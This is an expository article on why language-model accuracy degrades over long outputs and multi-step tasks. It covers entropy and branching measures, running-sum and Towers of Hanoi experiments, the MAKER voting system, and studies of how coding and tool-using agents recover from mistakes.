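In one series of training checkpoints, the branching factor for story writing was 4.05 for the base model, 2.35 after training on example answers and 2.17 after training on preferences. If those averages held for 500 tokens, or about a page, the base model would have about 10^304 effectively different stories and the final model about 10^168. Both numbers are tiny fractions of the roughly 10^2349 possible sequences, but the final model would still have far more stories than anyone could read.

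A narrower distribution makes the sampling settings matter less. On science and mathematics exam questions, the Llama-3-70B base model scored 78.0% at temperature 0.6 with top-p at 0.9, and 63.5% at temperature 1 without truncation. The same change lowered the aligned version's score only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost more than the aligned 70B model, falling from 63.0% to 50.5%.

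The branching factor measures how many continuations are probable under the model, whether or not they are good. It also doesn't show at which steps the choices occur. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one two-token text has two options at each step, and another has four options at the first step and one at the second. Both have four possible outputs and a branching factor of 2.

### How entropy drifts over a long output

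In most of the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the branching factor fell as the output grew, even when the prompt was random characters and gave the model no meaningful plan to follow. To find the cause, they replaced the opening tokens of an output with random ones and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again, in both base and aligned models. This suggests that a model's choices narrow because it conditions on its own text.

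By contrast, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* that entropy per step rose as outputs grew longer. They studied base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens, 5,000 times per dataset. On text written by people, the models' average surprise per token stayed level or fell slightly, so the rise came from the models continuing their own output.

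Different sampling settings explain much of this disagreement. Yang and colleagues used top-p sampling, which cuts off the least likely tokens, while Cao and colleagues measured the models' full distributions. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) changed only the temperature in the base model Llama-3.1-70B. Entropy fell over the output at low temperatures, rose at high ones and stayed about flat at temperature 1. They used only 20 continuations per temperature, so they could have missed a slow rise at temperature 1. They also found evidence that expected tokens in the context lower the entropy of the next prediction. Low temperatures produce more expected text, which would then make later predictions more confident.

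Whether entropy rises or falls over the course of an answer can also differ between models. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) compared entropy in the first and last fifths of answers to questions about common misconceptions. Entropy fell from 0.53 to 0.002 nats in a DeepSeek model and also fell in a LLaMA model, but it roughly doubled in models from the Gemma and Qwen families.

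Cao and colleagues explain the rise with a simple model of rare tokens, which assumes that a language model derails whenever it draws a token that appeared only once in its training data. With m training tokens, the chance of such a draw is proportional to m^(1/α − 1), where α describes how steeply word frequencies drop from common words to rare ones. For the programs in their study α was 1.5, so a thousand times more data would cut the chance to a tenth. For the stories it was 1.11, and the same improvement would take about 10^10 times more data. Their measurements followed this pattern. Larger models drifted less than small ones on code, but almost as much on Wikipedia articles and stories.

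So in plain sampling from a base model, the chance of a bad token probably rises along the output, which is worse than the constant error rate assumed in p^n. Truncation and further training lower entropy, but low entropy doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model may be confident because its output follows a sound plan or because the output has begun to repeat. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) states that it is poorly understood whether longer outputs stay informative or become redundant.

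Distant context also matters in human writing. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that predictions often keep improving with up to about 10,000 characters (several pages) of preceding text. A continuation that seems fine after one paragraph may contradict something several pages back, so the number of plausible long texts grows more slowly with length than short passages would suggest.

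### A minority of tokens carries most of the choice

Entropy varies widely from token to token, which an average doesn't show. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had the reasoning model Qwen3-8B work through problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and recorded the entropy of over a million tokens. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, which means that one option had nearly all the probability. Only 20% were above 0.672 nats, roughly the entropy of a fair coin toss.

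The tokens with the highest entropy were often words such as "however", "because" and "suppose", where the reasoning can change direction. Wang, Yu and colleagues call them forking tokens. The tokens with the lowest entropy were word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas. The paper's evidence that forking tokens affect results comes from an experiment that used one temperature for them and another for all other tokens. Lowering the temperature for forking tokens hurt scores much more than lowering it for the others. Raising it for the other tokens could produce nonsense, while raising it for forking tokens did far less harm.

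Wang, Yu and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy for the updates. Qwen3-32B trained this way scored 7.7 points higher on the 2024 AIME and 11.0 points higher on the 2025 AIME than when trained on all tokens. Each test has only 30 problems, so 11 points is about three problems. The 8-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way. Training on only the other 80% of tokens made results much worse.

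*What Broke & Why* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small test that compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on 2,048 tokens from 32 mathematics problems. The half of the tokens with higher entropy accounted for 99.8% of the change in the model's predictions, and the top 10% for 70.3%. Part of this is unavoidable, because training that favours some of a model's existing answers can hardly change the prediction where one token already has 99.9% of the probability. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) uses a mathematical bound to make a similar point, that whether an answer is right can give little information about a choice that was almost certain anyway. It therefore replaces the 20% cutoff with weights that vary gradually.

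High entropy does not make a token important. A model may give "but" and "however" similar probabilities when either would lead to the same answer, while a wrong digit given high probability can ruin a calculation. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) cites a warning from other researchers that most high-entropy tokens are not planning tokens. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) adds that high-entropy positions often produce low-probability tokens, and that emphasizing those tokens too much can make training unstable. The 20% figure therefore describes where a model is uncertain, not the share of consequential tokens that some critics of LeCun rely on.

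### What a narrow distribution costs when many attempts count

A narrow distribution helps a single attempt because it contains fewer bad tokens, but it can hurt a large set of attempts because they may all contain the same wrong choice. Suppose the obvious approach solves one problem, and only an unusual approach solves another. A model with a wide distribution tries the unusual approach 5% of the time and carries out either approach correctly 40% of the time. A model with a narrow distribution tries the unusual approach 0.1% of the time but carries out either approach correctly 90% of the time.

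| | Average success, one attempt | Average chance of a success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Wide model | 20% | 93% |
| Narrow model | 45% | 54% |

The narrow model is more than twice as good on one attempt, but the wide model solves far more problems given a hundred attempts. This is one reason researchers worry about models losing variety after training on rewards.

At temperature zero, extra attempts at the same prompt add nothing, because every run gives the same text. Helcig and Jaggi (2026), in *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models*, tested a way to get varied answers from LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which is not autoregressive and fills in the tokens of an answer over several rounds, not necessarily from left to right. They ran ten attempts side by side and lowered a token's score at a position whenever other attempts had already chosen it there. A vote among the ten answers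 got 80.4% of GSM8K problems right, compared with 77.1% for a vote among ten ordinary random samples and 70.2% for one greedy answer. A vote can pick only an answer that some attempt produced, and the gain came mainly from problems where at least one attempt now reached the right answer.

Raising the temperature also adds variety, but much of it may be in wording or mistakes. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found that failed reasoning attempts had higher token entropy than successful ones. In an exploratory analysis, models that kept more distinct strategies among their correct solutions tended to do better on pass@64. This link is tentative because a language model judged whether the reasoning was valid.

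The point where attempts branch also matters. Attempts that share their first 200 tokens may share a bad plan, like the 25 programs written from one wrong sketch, which is a reason to branch early. Yang and colleagues concluded that late branching is harmful because accuracy dropped sharply when a small reasoning model wrote new continuations of its outputs from the 25th or the 200th token. But averaged over many outputs, a continuation drawn with the same settings has the same chance of being right as the one it replaces. Something else must have caused the drop, such as different settings or a selection of outputs that had already succeeded.

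## Simple tasks made very long: running sums and the Towers of Hanoi

Errors in an essay are hard to locate because an essay can continue in many acceptable ways. Researchers who want to count errors therefore use very long tasks with a definite right answer, such as adding numbers or moving disks between pegs. Each step is easy, so a failure late in the run must come from the length.

### A running sum with nothing to plan

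Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, a model that receives "alarm" and then "coach" should report 88 and then 57.

This design rules out two common explanations for failure, poor planning and lack of knowledge, because each turn specifies which number to add and the dictionary stays in the prompt. The task therefore tests only execution, meaning carrying out a plan the model has been given.

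The main test used seven openly available models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma3 family (4 to 27 billion). They had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the smallest in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to fail that often. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, even though their first-turn accuracy had almost no room to improve.

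The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers. When they were given each number and only had to keep a running total, they did much better than on the full task but still slowly got worse. The difficulty therefore seems to come from keeping a total while also looking up numbers. About a tenth of answers broke the required format, a failure unrelated to arithmetic. Qwen3-8B broke it more often because it wrote out the addition where only the total was allowed.

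### Long context or earlier mistakes

Accuracy per turn might fall because a long context is harder to use, whatever it contains, or because its own earlier mistakes in the context lead the model to make more. The context and the number of mistakes grow together in an ordinary run, so to separate their effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and then measured accuracy at turn 100.

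Even when the whole history was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than on the first turn, which is the effect of length alone. Errors in the history lowered accuracy further, and the drop grew with the share of errors. A turn wasn't marked wrong for starting from a wrong total, so this further drop reflects more than old mistakes carried forward. Sinha and colleagues call the effect self-conditioning. They suggest that models trained to predict likely text tend to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

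Increasing model size solved only one of the two problems. Three models with over 200 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they still got worse as the share of errors in the history rose.

Thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering, did not self-condition. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models had about the same accuracy at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct results rather than likely continuations. They also suggest that the models may have approached each turn afresh because the experiment removed the reasoning from earlier turns.

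Simpler remedies worked less well. Gemma3 models told to reason step by step still self-conditioned. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner, and Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new mistakes while checking. Showing a model only the most recent turns helped a good deal. This works for a running sum because the model needs only the last total and the dictionary, but many tasks depend on much earlier information.

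### Which part of a long task fails

Keeping a running total takes several skills, so you can't tell from a wrong answer which one failed. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored the parts of a 400-step task separately. At each step, Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, received a record with a code and two numbers. It had to number the record, copy the code and add the two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

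In 20 runs, the model never lost count, and it made copying or addition mistakes at about 0.4% of steps throughout. But its hazard rate for errors in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the task to 1.1% in the second. The model got no worse at spotting codes it had seen 5 or 40 steps earlier. The extra errors came from repeats 150 or more steps apart, which could only occur later in the run, and from new codes wrongly reported as duplicates. The model made one error of this second kind among 3,860 new codes in the first half and 39 among 3,740 in the second.

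This part of the task became harder as the list of codes grew, so its error rate could rise even without self-conditioning. Serval checked this by counting only steps with no errors before them. The rate still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, though five errors are too few to be conclusive.

In another experiment, Serval tested whether the model would recover from an error by changing one of its own counts to a number ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. Serval scored all the later counts as wrong, but they would be correct under the scoring that Sinha and colleagues use for single steps, because the model added one each time. A model can therefore have high step accuracy and still give a useless final answer.

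When software stated the true count before every message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps. In a harder version of the task, where irrelevant text before each message kept disrupting the count, a single reminder corrected it for the rest of the run in only 4 of 15 runs. The reminders came from an experimenter who knew the answer, whereas a working system would need its own reliable record. The experiments covered one family of small models, run without thinking, so they don't show how often current leading models lose count.

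### How much length a gain in accuracy buys

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed at most six words. Thinking models handled far longer lists. The last column of the table gives the error rate per step that would produce these lengths if accuracy followed p^n.

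| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These figures imply a step accuracy of 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Claude 4 Sonnet. A short test would not detect this gap of 0.04 percentage points, but it corresponds to a fivefold difference in task length, which illustrates the paper's point about small gains in accuracy. The models date from 2025. A thinking model can correct itself before it answers, so the implied rates cover only the errors left in its answers.

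The gains are small only in percentage points. A model has to halve its error rate for each doubling of its horizon length, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25%. The formula doesn't predict whether the next halving will be harder than the last.

Differences in reliability also compound in newer models. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tested models on computer tasks made of several segments. Among runs that reached a given segment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed it 88% of the time on average and GLM-5.3-Flash 74%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all six segments in 47% of runs, and GLM-5.3-Flash in 16%. These figures don't show whether accuracy stays constant across segments, because the averages are geometric means of the segment pass rates. Raising them to the sixth power gives the overall success rate by definition, even if later segments are much harder.

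### Accuracy that holds and then collapses

If step accuracy falls as tasks get longer, a gain in accuracy increases the length a model can manage by less than p^n predicts. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a steep fall of this kind in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models to shift every letter of a string along the alphabet, add long numbers, or multiply strings of symbols used in quantum mechanics. The models had no calculators or other tools, and an answer counted as correct only if all of it was right.

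With a constant error rate, success would decline exponentially from the start. Instead it stayed close to perfect up to some length and then dropped faster than an exponential. This happened in all 19 combinations of model and task. The length at which half the answers were right ranged from 7 to 344 letters, digits or symbols. Hou and colleagues describe the drop with the formula

success(N) = exp(−β₀ · N · α^(N−1))

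where N is the length, β₀ is the error rate at the shortest length and α is the factor by which the error rate grows with each added step. If α is 1, the formula gives ordinary exponential decay. In their data α lay between 1.003 and 1.10. The table compares an invented case, with β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.03, to a constant error rate that gives the same 50% horizon length.

| Length | Constant error rate | Growing error rate |
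|---|---|---|
| 38 steps | 71% | 89% |
| 76 steps | 50% | 50% |
| 152 steps | 25% | 0.0002% |

In this example, cutting β₀ to a tenth raises the 50% point only from 76 steps to 134. With a constant error rate, the same cut would raise it tenfold. The size of this gap depends on the formula, and the data don't settle which formula is right, since another one fitted better in 14 of the 19 cases. All 19 cases are inconsistent with constant, independent errors. Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain the result, because they make success decline more slowly, not faster.

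The cause is less clear. Early errors may lead to later ones, but longer problems also have longer inputs, which could raise the error rate at every position. Each prompt also contained ten problems, so the language model had to write far more than a single answer of length N. Hou and colleagues propose a model from the physics of magnets, in which right and wrong positions influence one another at random. They say it imitates the shape of the drop but doesn't explain how the network produces it.

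Splitting the work also tests whether every step has the same chance of error. If each step had the same chance p of being right, a model would do equally well with 100 steps in one answer or 50 in each of two, because p^50 · p^50 equals p^100. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied symbols in separate parts, the length at which half its answers were right rose from about 80 to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash gained much less by the strict standard, because it often made mistakes when combining the parts. Even when all the parts were right, it combined them correctly only 82% of the time with two parts and 76% with three.

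Some of these models reason before answering, so thinking doesn't prevent a collapse within one long answer. This is compatible with Sinha and colleagues' finding that thinking removes self-conditioning, because they tested the effect of mistakes in earlier turns, with the reasoning from those turns removed.

### The dispute over the Towers of Hanoi

In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. They may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. A simple rule gives every move, and a program can check each one.

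Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used this and three other puzzles to test thinking models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and beyond a certain size they solved almost none. Close to that size they started to write less reasoning, although most were far below their output limits. Putting the solution method into the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned to reason in a way that carries over to harder problems.

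Some of this collapse would appear even if the models made errors at a constant rate. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. The table shows this chance, assuming 99.5% accuracy per move.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 6 | 63 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

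A graph of success rate against the number of disks therefore shows a sudden collapse, even though no move is harder than any other. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models failed at execution. They think the models must have learned the method, because the models followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong. That would also explain why putting the method into the prompt made no difference.

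But a constant error rate doesn't fit all the evidence. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. If the error rate were constant and half of the first errors came before move 40, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would fail about four in ten of the five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves. It almost always solved them. It also failed before move 50 with twelve disks, although it got past move 100 with ten. Each move seems to have been less accurate in the larger puzzles, much as Hou and colleagues found for other tasks.

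*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also objected to the format, arguing that a long solution is not necessarily a difficult one, because each Hanoi move takes very little thought. Listing all 32,767 moves for 15 disks would take over 300,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, but the Apple experiments allowed only 64,000. The comment reported that the models did very well on 15 disks when they could write a short program to print the moves. These tests, which it calls preliminary, suggest that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out themselves for thousands of moves.

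In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks but pointed out that failures began at 100 to 200 moves, well within the output limits. They rejected programs and other tools because they wanted to test the models' own reasoning. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, and it still failed at eight disks. They took this as evidence that long sampling wasn't the main cause of the failures. However, errors can accumulate without random draws, since a model's most likely token can also be wrong.

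Shojaee and colleagues' best evidence that length doesn't explain the failures comes from River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. With three pairs the solution takes 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong after about four. Eleven moves are too few for output limits or a small error rate to matter. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle in training. The River Crossing failures therefore suggest a problem with planning, whereas Hanoi is more a test of execution.

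### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks without one wrong move. The puzzle needs 1,048,575 moves at that size. MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning.

In MAKER, each call to the model produces only one move. The prompt contains the general method, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model outputs the next move and the resulting position. Software passes only that move and position to the next call, so the context never grows or includes a record of earlier mistakes. In tests of single moves, the error rate hardly changed as the number of disks increased.

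For each move, the system collects several replies and counts each as a vote. It accepts an answer once it leads every other answer by a set number of votes, which was three in the full run. Because the vote takes place before the next move, a single wrong reply rarely causes a wrong move.

The system also discards replies that are over 750 tokens long or in the wrong format, and asks again. Early tests had shown that both kinds were more likely to be wrong. In the full run, about one in ten replies longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter replies. Discarding the flagged replies had little effect on the average error rate, because they were rare, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. That reduction mattered more, because voting easily corrects scattered errors but has trouble when the model keeps making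 the same one.

### How large the lead has to be

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, because a wrong answer is less likely to win when the wrong votes are split among several. Voting stops when one answer leads by k votes.

With a required lead of three, the right answer might win by five votes to two. Any particular order of those votes has probability p⁵(1 − p)². If every vote went the other way, the wrong answer would win by five to two, with probability p²(1 − p)⁵. The first outcome is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely as the second. The ratio would be the same for a score of three to nil or ten to seven, because the winner always has exactly three votes more. For a lead of k, then, the odds in favour of the right answer are (p/(1 − p))^k to 1, and

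P(one step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For a task of s steps with independent votes, the chance that every step is right is this number to the power s. Setting it equal to a target t and solving for k gives, for long tasks,

k ≈ [ln(s) − ln(−ln(t))] / ln(p/(1 − p))

rounded up to a whole number. The length of the task enters only through its logarithm, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead. The table shows the effect for the 20-disk puzzle if each vote is right 99% of the time.

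| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move | Expected wrong moves in the task | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | about 10^−4577 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | about 10^−46 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 98.9% |

The formula gives k ≈ 3.7 for a 95% chance of success, so the system needs a lead of four. It would need a lead of six for a billion steps and seven for a trillion. A lead of four takes about 4.1 votes per move on average, because nearly all votes agree. GPT-4.1-mini was wrong much less often than 1% of the time, so a lead of three was enough in the real run.

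Repeating whole attempts could not achieve this, because each attempt has a 10^−4577 chance of success and pass@k stays practically zero for any number of attempts that anyone could run. Voting after each move works because it keeps every correct move and discards only the wrong ones.

The number of moves per vote matters for the same reason. If each vote covered 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only one reply in about 23,000 would be entirely correct, and the system would need very many replies before any correct answer built up a lead. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost of running the system grows exponentially with the number of moves per vote. With one move per vote, the cost grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

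### What voting requires

Voting depends on being able to separate the steps. In the Towers of Hanoi, the model needs only the positions of the disks and the previous move, so each call can start with a clean context. But a model writing a novel or a program may need information about a decision made hundreds of pages or files earlier. Leaving it out of the prompt could cause new errors, and including the whole history would bring back the problems of a long context.

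The approach also needs a known plan. Meyerson and colleagues put the method into every prompt and decided beforehand what counted as one step. The result therefore shows that a small model can carry out a simple rule reliably enough for voting to remove its errors, but not that the model could have worked out the method or divided up the task. The researchers acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, and chose it because they could check every move.

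Finally, the right answer has to be more likely than any single wrong one. It doesn't need a majority if the wrong votes are split among different answers. But if one wrong answer gets 60% of the votes and the right answer 40%, a rule that requires a lead of four votes will pick the wrong answer about 84% of the time, and requiring a larger lead makes that more likely. One such step in a million would probably ruin the task. In the real run, one move took 18 rounds of voting before an answer had a large enough lead.

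This may help explain why voting improved results only slightly for Sinha and colleagues, who had Gemma3-12B answer each turn of the running sum several times without written reasoning and took the most common total. All the votes in a turn shared the same long history, including any mistakes in it, so they could easily be wrong in the same way. The Hanoi votes came from prompts without a long history, and the model could reason before each move.

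Meyerson and colleagues have started to test whether models can also divide up a task themselves, and they call the early results promising. In their test, some model calls split a multiplication of large numbers into smaller problems, and others vote on which split to use. But two plans can be worded differently and be equally good, so the system can't just count identical answers, and a bad split that wins the vote would spoil every step that depends on it.

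## Where coding and tool-using agents go wrong in a run

A rule determines every move in the Towers of Hanoi, but an agent repairing a program can start by reading the code, running it or searching for the error message, and any of these may lead to a working fix. Its tools can also reveal mistakes, for example through a failed test, and the agent can then try again. It can reverse a bad edit, but it can't recall an email it has sent. Its chance of success therefore depends on how often it makes mistakes, how often it repairs them, and how many can't be repaired.

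### A model with three states

Wang and colleagues' repair example, which earlier gave the share of runs that were clean after 100 steps, comes from a model with three states. A clean run contains no uncorrected error. A contaminated run carries an error that the agent could still repair, and a failed run is lost for good. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability r and fails with probability b. If c, x and f are the shares of runs that are clean, contaminated and failed, one step changes them to

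- c′ = (1 − q)c + rx
- x′ = qc + (1 − r − b)x
- f′ = f + bx

Wang and colleagues chose q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 as an illustration. All runs start clean, so after one step 97% are clean and 3% contaminated. With r = 0.25, the clean share after two steps is 0.97 × 97% + 0.25 × 3%, or 94.8%, and 0.15% of runs have failed. Repeating the calculation gives the table below. Survival is the share of runs, clean or contaminated, that have not failed.

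| Steps | Clean, no recovery | Survival, no recovery | Clean, 25% recovery | Survival, 25% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.7% | 94.5% | 88.1% | 96.8% |
| 50 | 21.8% | 43.0% | 73.1% | 80.5% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 11.0% | 58.0% | 63.9% |

Recovery hardly matters in the first ten steps, because few errors have had time to become fatal. Over 100 steps, it raises survival from 11% to 64%, and it moves the point at which half the runs have failed from step 44 to step 153. Every error eventually ruins the run without recovery, but only one in six does with it, because a contaminated run is five times as likely to be repaired at the next step as to fail.

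Making fewer errors helps about as much as repairing more of them. Starting from 25% recovery, doubling the recovery rate raises survival at 100 steps to 77%, and halving the rate of new errors raises it to 79%. Adding recovery matters most when an agent has none, since halving the error rate then raises survival only from 11% to 31%.

### What agents do after a first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models. In 1,851 of them the agent worked in a computer terminal, in 565 it fixed problems in real software projects, and in 102 it analysed biological data. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third resolved their disagreements.

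Agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of the runs where they made a mistake. In 38.5% of the runs with a mistake, they never acknowledged the first one. Agents that noticed the mistake usually did so because an error message appeared. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught it in about one run in seven.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that agents fail long tasks because they rarely catch and reverse an early mistake, not because they make more mistakes than on short tasks. But the error rate determines how many runs contain a mistake to reverse. In the software projects, where runs averaged 28 steps, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong. If that rate were constant, about 57% of 28-step runs would contain a mistake. At a rate of 1%, about 25% would.

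Agents acknowledged their first mistake about twice as often as they recovered from it, so noticing a mistake is not enough. In the software projects, agents overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. In the terminal tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. The researchers explain this difference by saying that software tests catch errors the agent has missed and confirm when a fix works, while a terminal gives less useful feedback. The tasks also differed in other ways, and the researchers call their findings on recovery and the comparison between domains "directional".

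The annotators were supposed to mark a step as wrong only if it led away from every path that could still solve the task. Taken literally, this rule would make recovery impossible, yet 30.5% of runs recovered. This shows how hard it is to recognize a fatal error when it happens, which also makes e in LeCun's formula hard to measure. The recovery figures exclude the roughly 43% of failed runs that had no identifiable first mistake.

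SWE-agent, a 2024 coding agent, recovered from errors on a smaller scale. The SWE-agent paper reports that its edits using GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. If the first figure counts each edit from its first attempt, about 78% worked immediately and the agent eventually fixed a little over half of the rest. Difficult edits are more likely to fail the first time, so they make up more of the edits that need a second attempt, and the lower figure therefore doesn't prove that failure made the agent worse. A successful edit doesn't mean that the agent solved the task.

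Wang and colleagues also traced errors through 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. The error that caused the failure typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of them. They often changed their next action but kept the false belief behind the error, and no response completely removed the error.

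The sample includes only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents recover from mistakes. Agents did repair some mistakes in these runs before a different one caused the failure. A Claude model annotated the runs. People had already marked the step they considered decisive in 88 of them, and the model placed the error within one step of it 59% of the time. The two can differ because the model was looking for the earliest error that led to the failure. Some failures did not begin with an agent's mistake. In one set of 58 runs, 26 ended because the model provider's content filter blocked a request.

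### Falling accuracy and inherited errors

If an agent rarely repairs its errors, its later steps will look less accurate even if it makes new errors at a constant rate. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found that average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. The study covered 10,664 runs by nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, both released in 2024. The models had to keep account balances, track a changing variable, edit a string of letters in order, or use a tool to follow a hidden chain of links.

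A fall in accuracy doesn't show that agents make new errors more often as they go on, because many of the later errors may result from earlier ones. In the string task, one wrong edit spoils every later version of the string. If a 30-step run had a 10% chance of a first error at each step and no correct steps after that error, average accuracy would be 59% in the first third and 7% in the last, even though the chance of a new error never changed. The actual fall was much smaller, which suggests that some errors did not spoil what followed or that some runs were much easier than others.

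The hidden chain gives better evidence that length itself causes failures, because following each link takes the same kind of action. Qwen2.5-72B always reached the end of chains with two or four links, but succeeded on only 87% of chains with eight links and 13% of those with sixteen. If accuracy per link stayed constant, doubling the length from eight to sixteen would square the success rate, to about 75%. The scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a drop this large. Mittal also found that outputs the software could not read as a valid action became more common as tasks got longer.

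Shortening the context did not help in this study. In the other three tasks, success fell faster with length when the model received a summary of the current state and only part of the history. Sinha and colleagues found that models kept a running total better when they saw only recent turns, but a running total needs only the last value, and a summary can introduce errors by omitting or misstating something.

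Another of Mittal's results is inconsistent with the paper's stated formula. The paper projects 42% success on eight-step tasks from an average step accuracy of 0.61, but 0.61^8 is about 2%. Averaging separate projections for strong and weak models could produce a higher figure, but then the average of 0.61 would be of little use for predicting any one agent's success.

### Do correlated errors make success less likely?

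Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that agents' errors are positively correlated, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. They claim that this makes the chance of getting every step right fall even faster than p^n. But if the average step accuracy stays the same, this kind of correlation makes that chance fall more slowly than p^n.

Take two steps, each with a chance ε of being wrong. The chance that both are right is

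P(both right) = (1 − ε)² + C

where C is the covariance, which is positive if errors tend to occur together. With ε = 0.1 and independent errors, both steps are right 81% of the time. If the errors always occur together, C is 0.09 and both steps are right 90% of the time. The upper bound that Khanal and colleagues give would be about 75%, which is impossible for two steps that are each right 90% of the time and always fail together.

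Correlation makes the number of errors vary more between runs. If the average number of errors is fixed, runs with many errors must be balanced by runs with few or none, so this variation can increase the chance of a perfect run. The proof correctly notes the extra variation but treats it as if it could only reduce that chance.

Complete success is more likely when errors persist from one step to the next or share a cause than when errors are independent. If an error is especially likely after another error, it must be less likely than average after a correct step, so a run that has started well tends to continue well. With three or more steps, positive correlation between every pair of errors is not enough to make complete success more likely, because that also depends on how often larger groups of errors occur together.

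In Rahman and colleagues' figures for software projects, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. If the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was wrong, about 4.8% of all steps are wrong in the long run. The table compares this pattern with independent errors at the same average rate, and with an invented case in which 8.5% of runs have a 48% error rate at every step and the rest have a 0.8% error rate.

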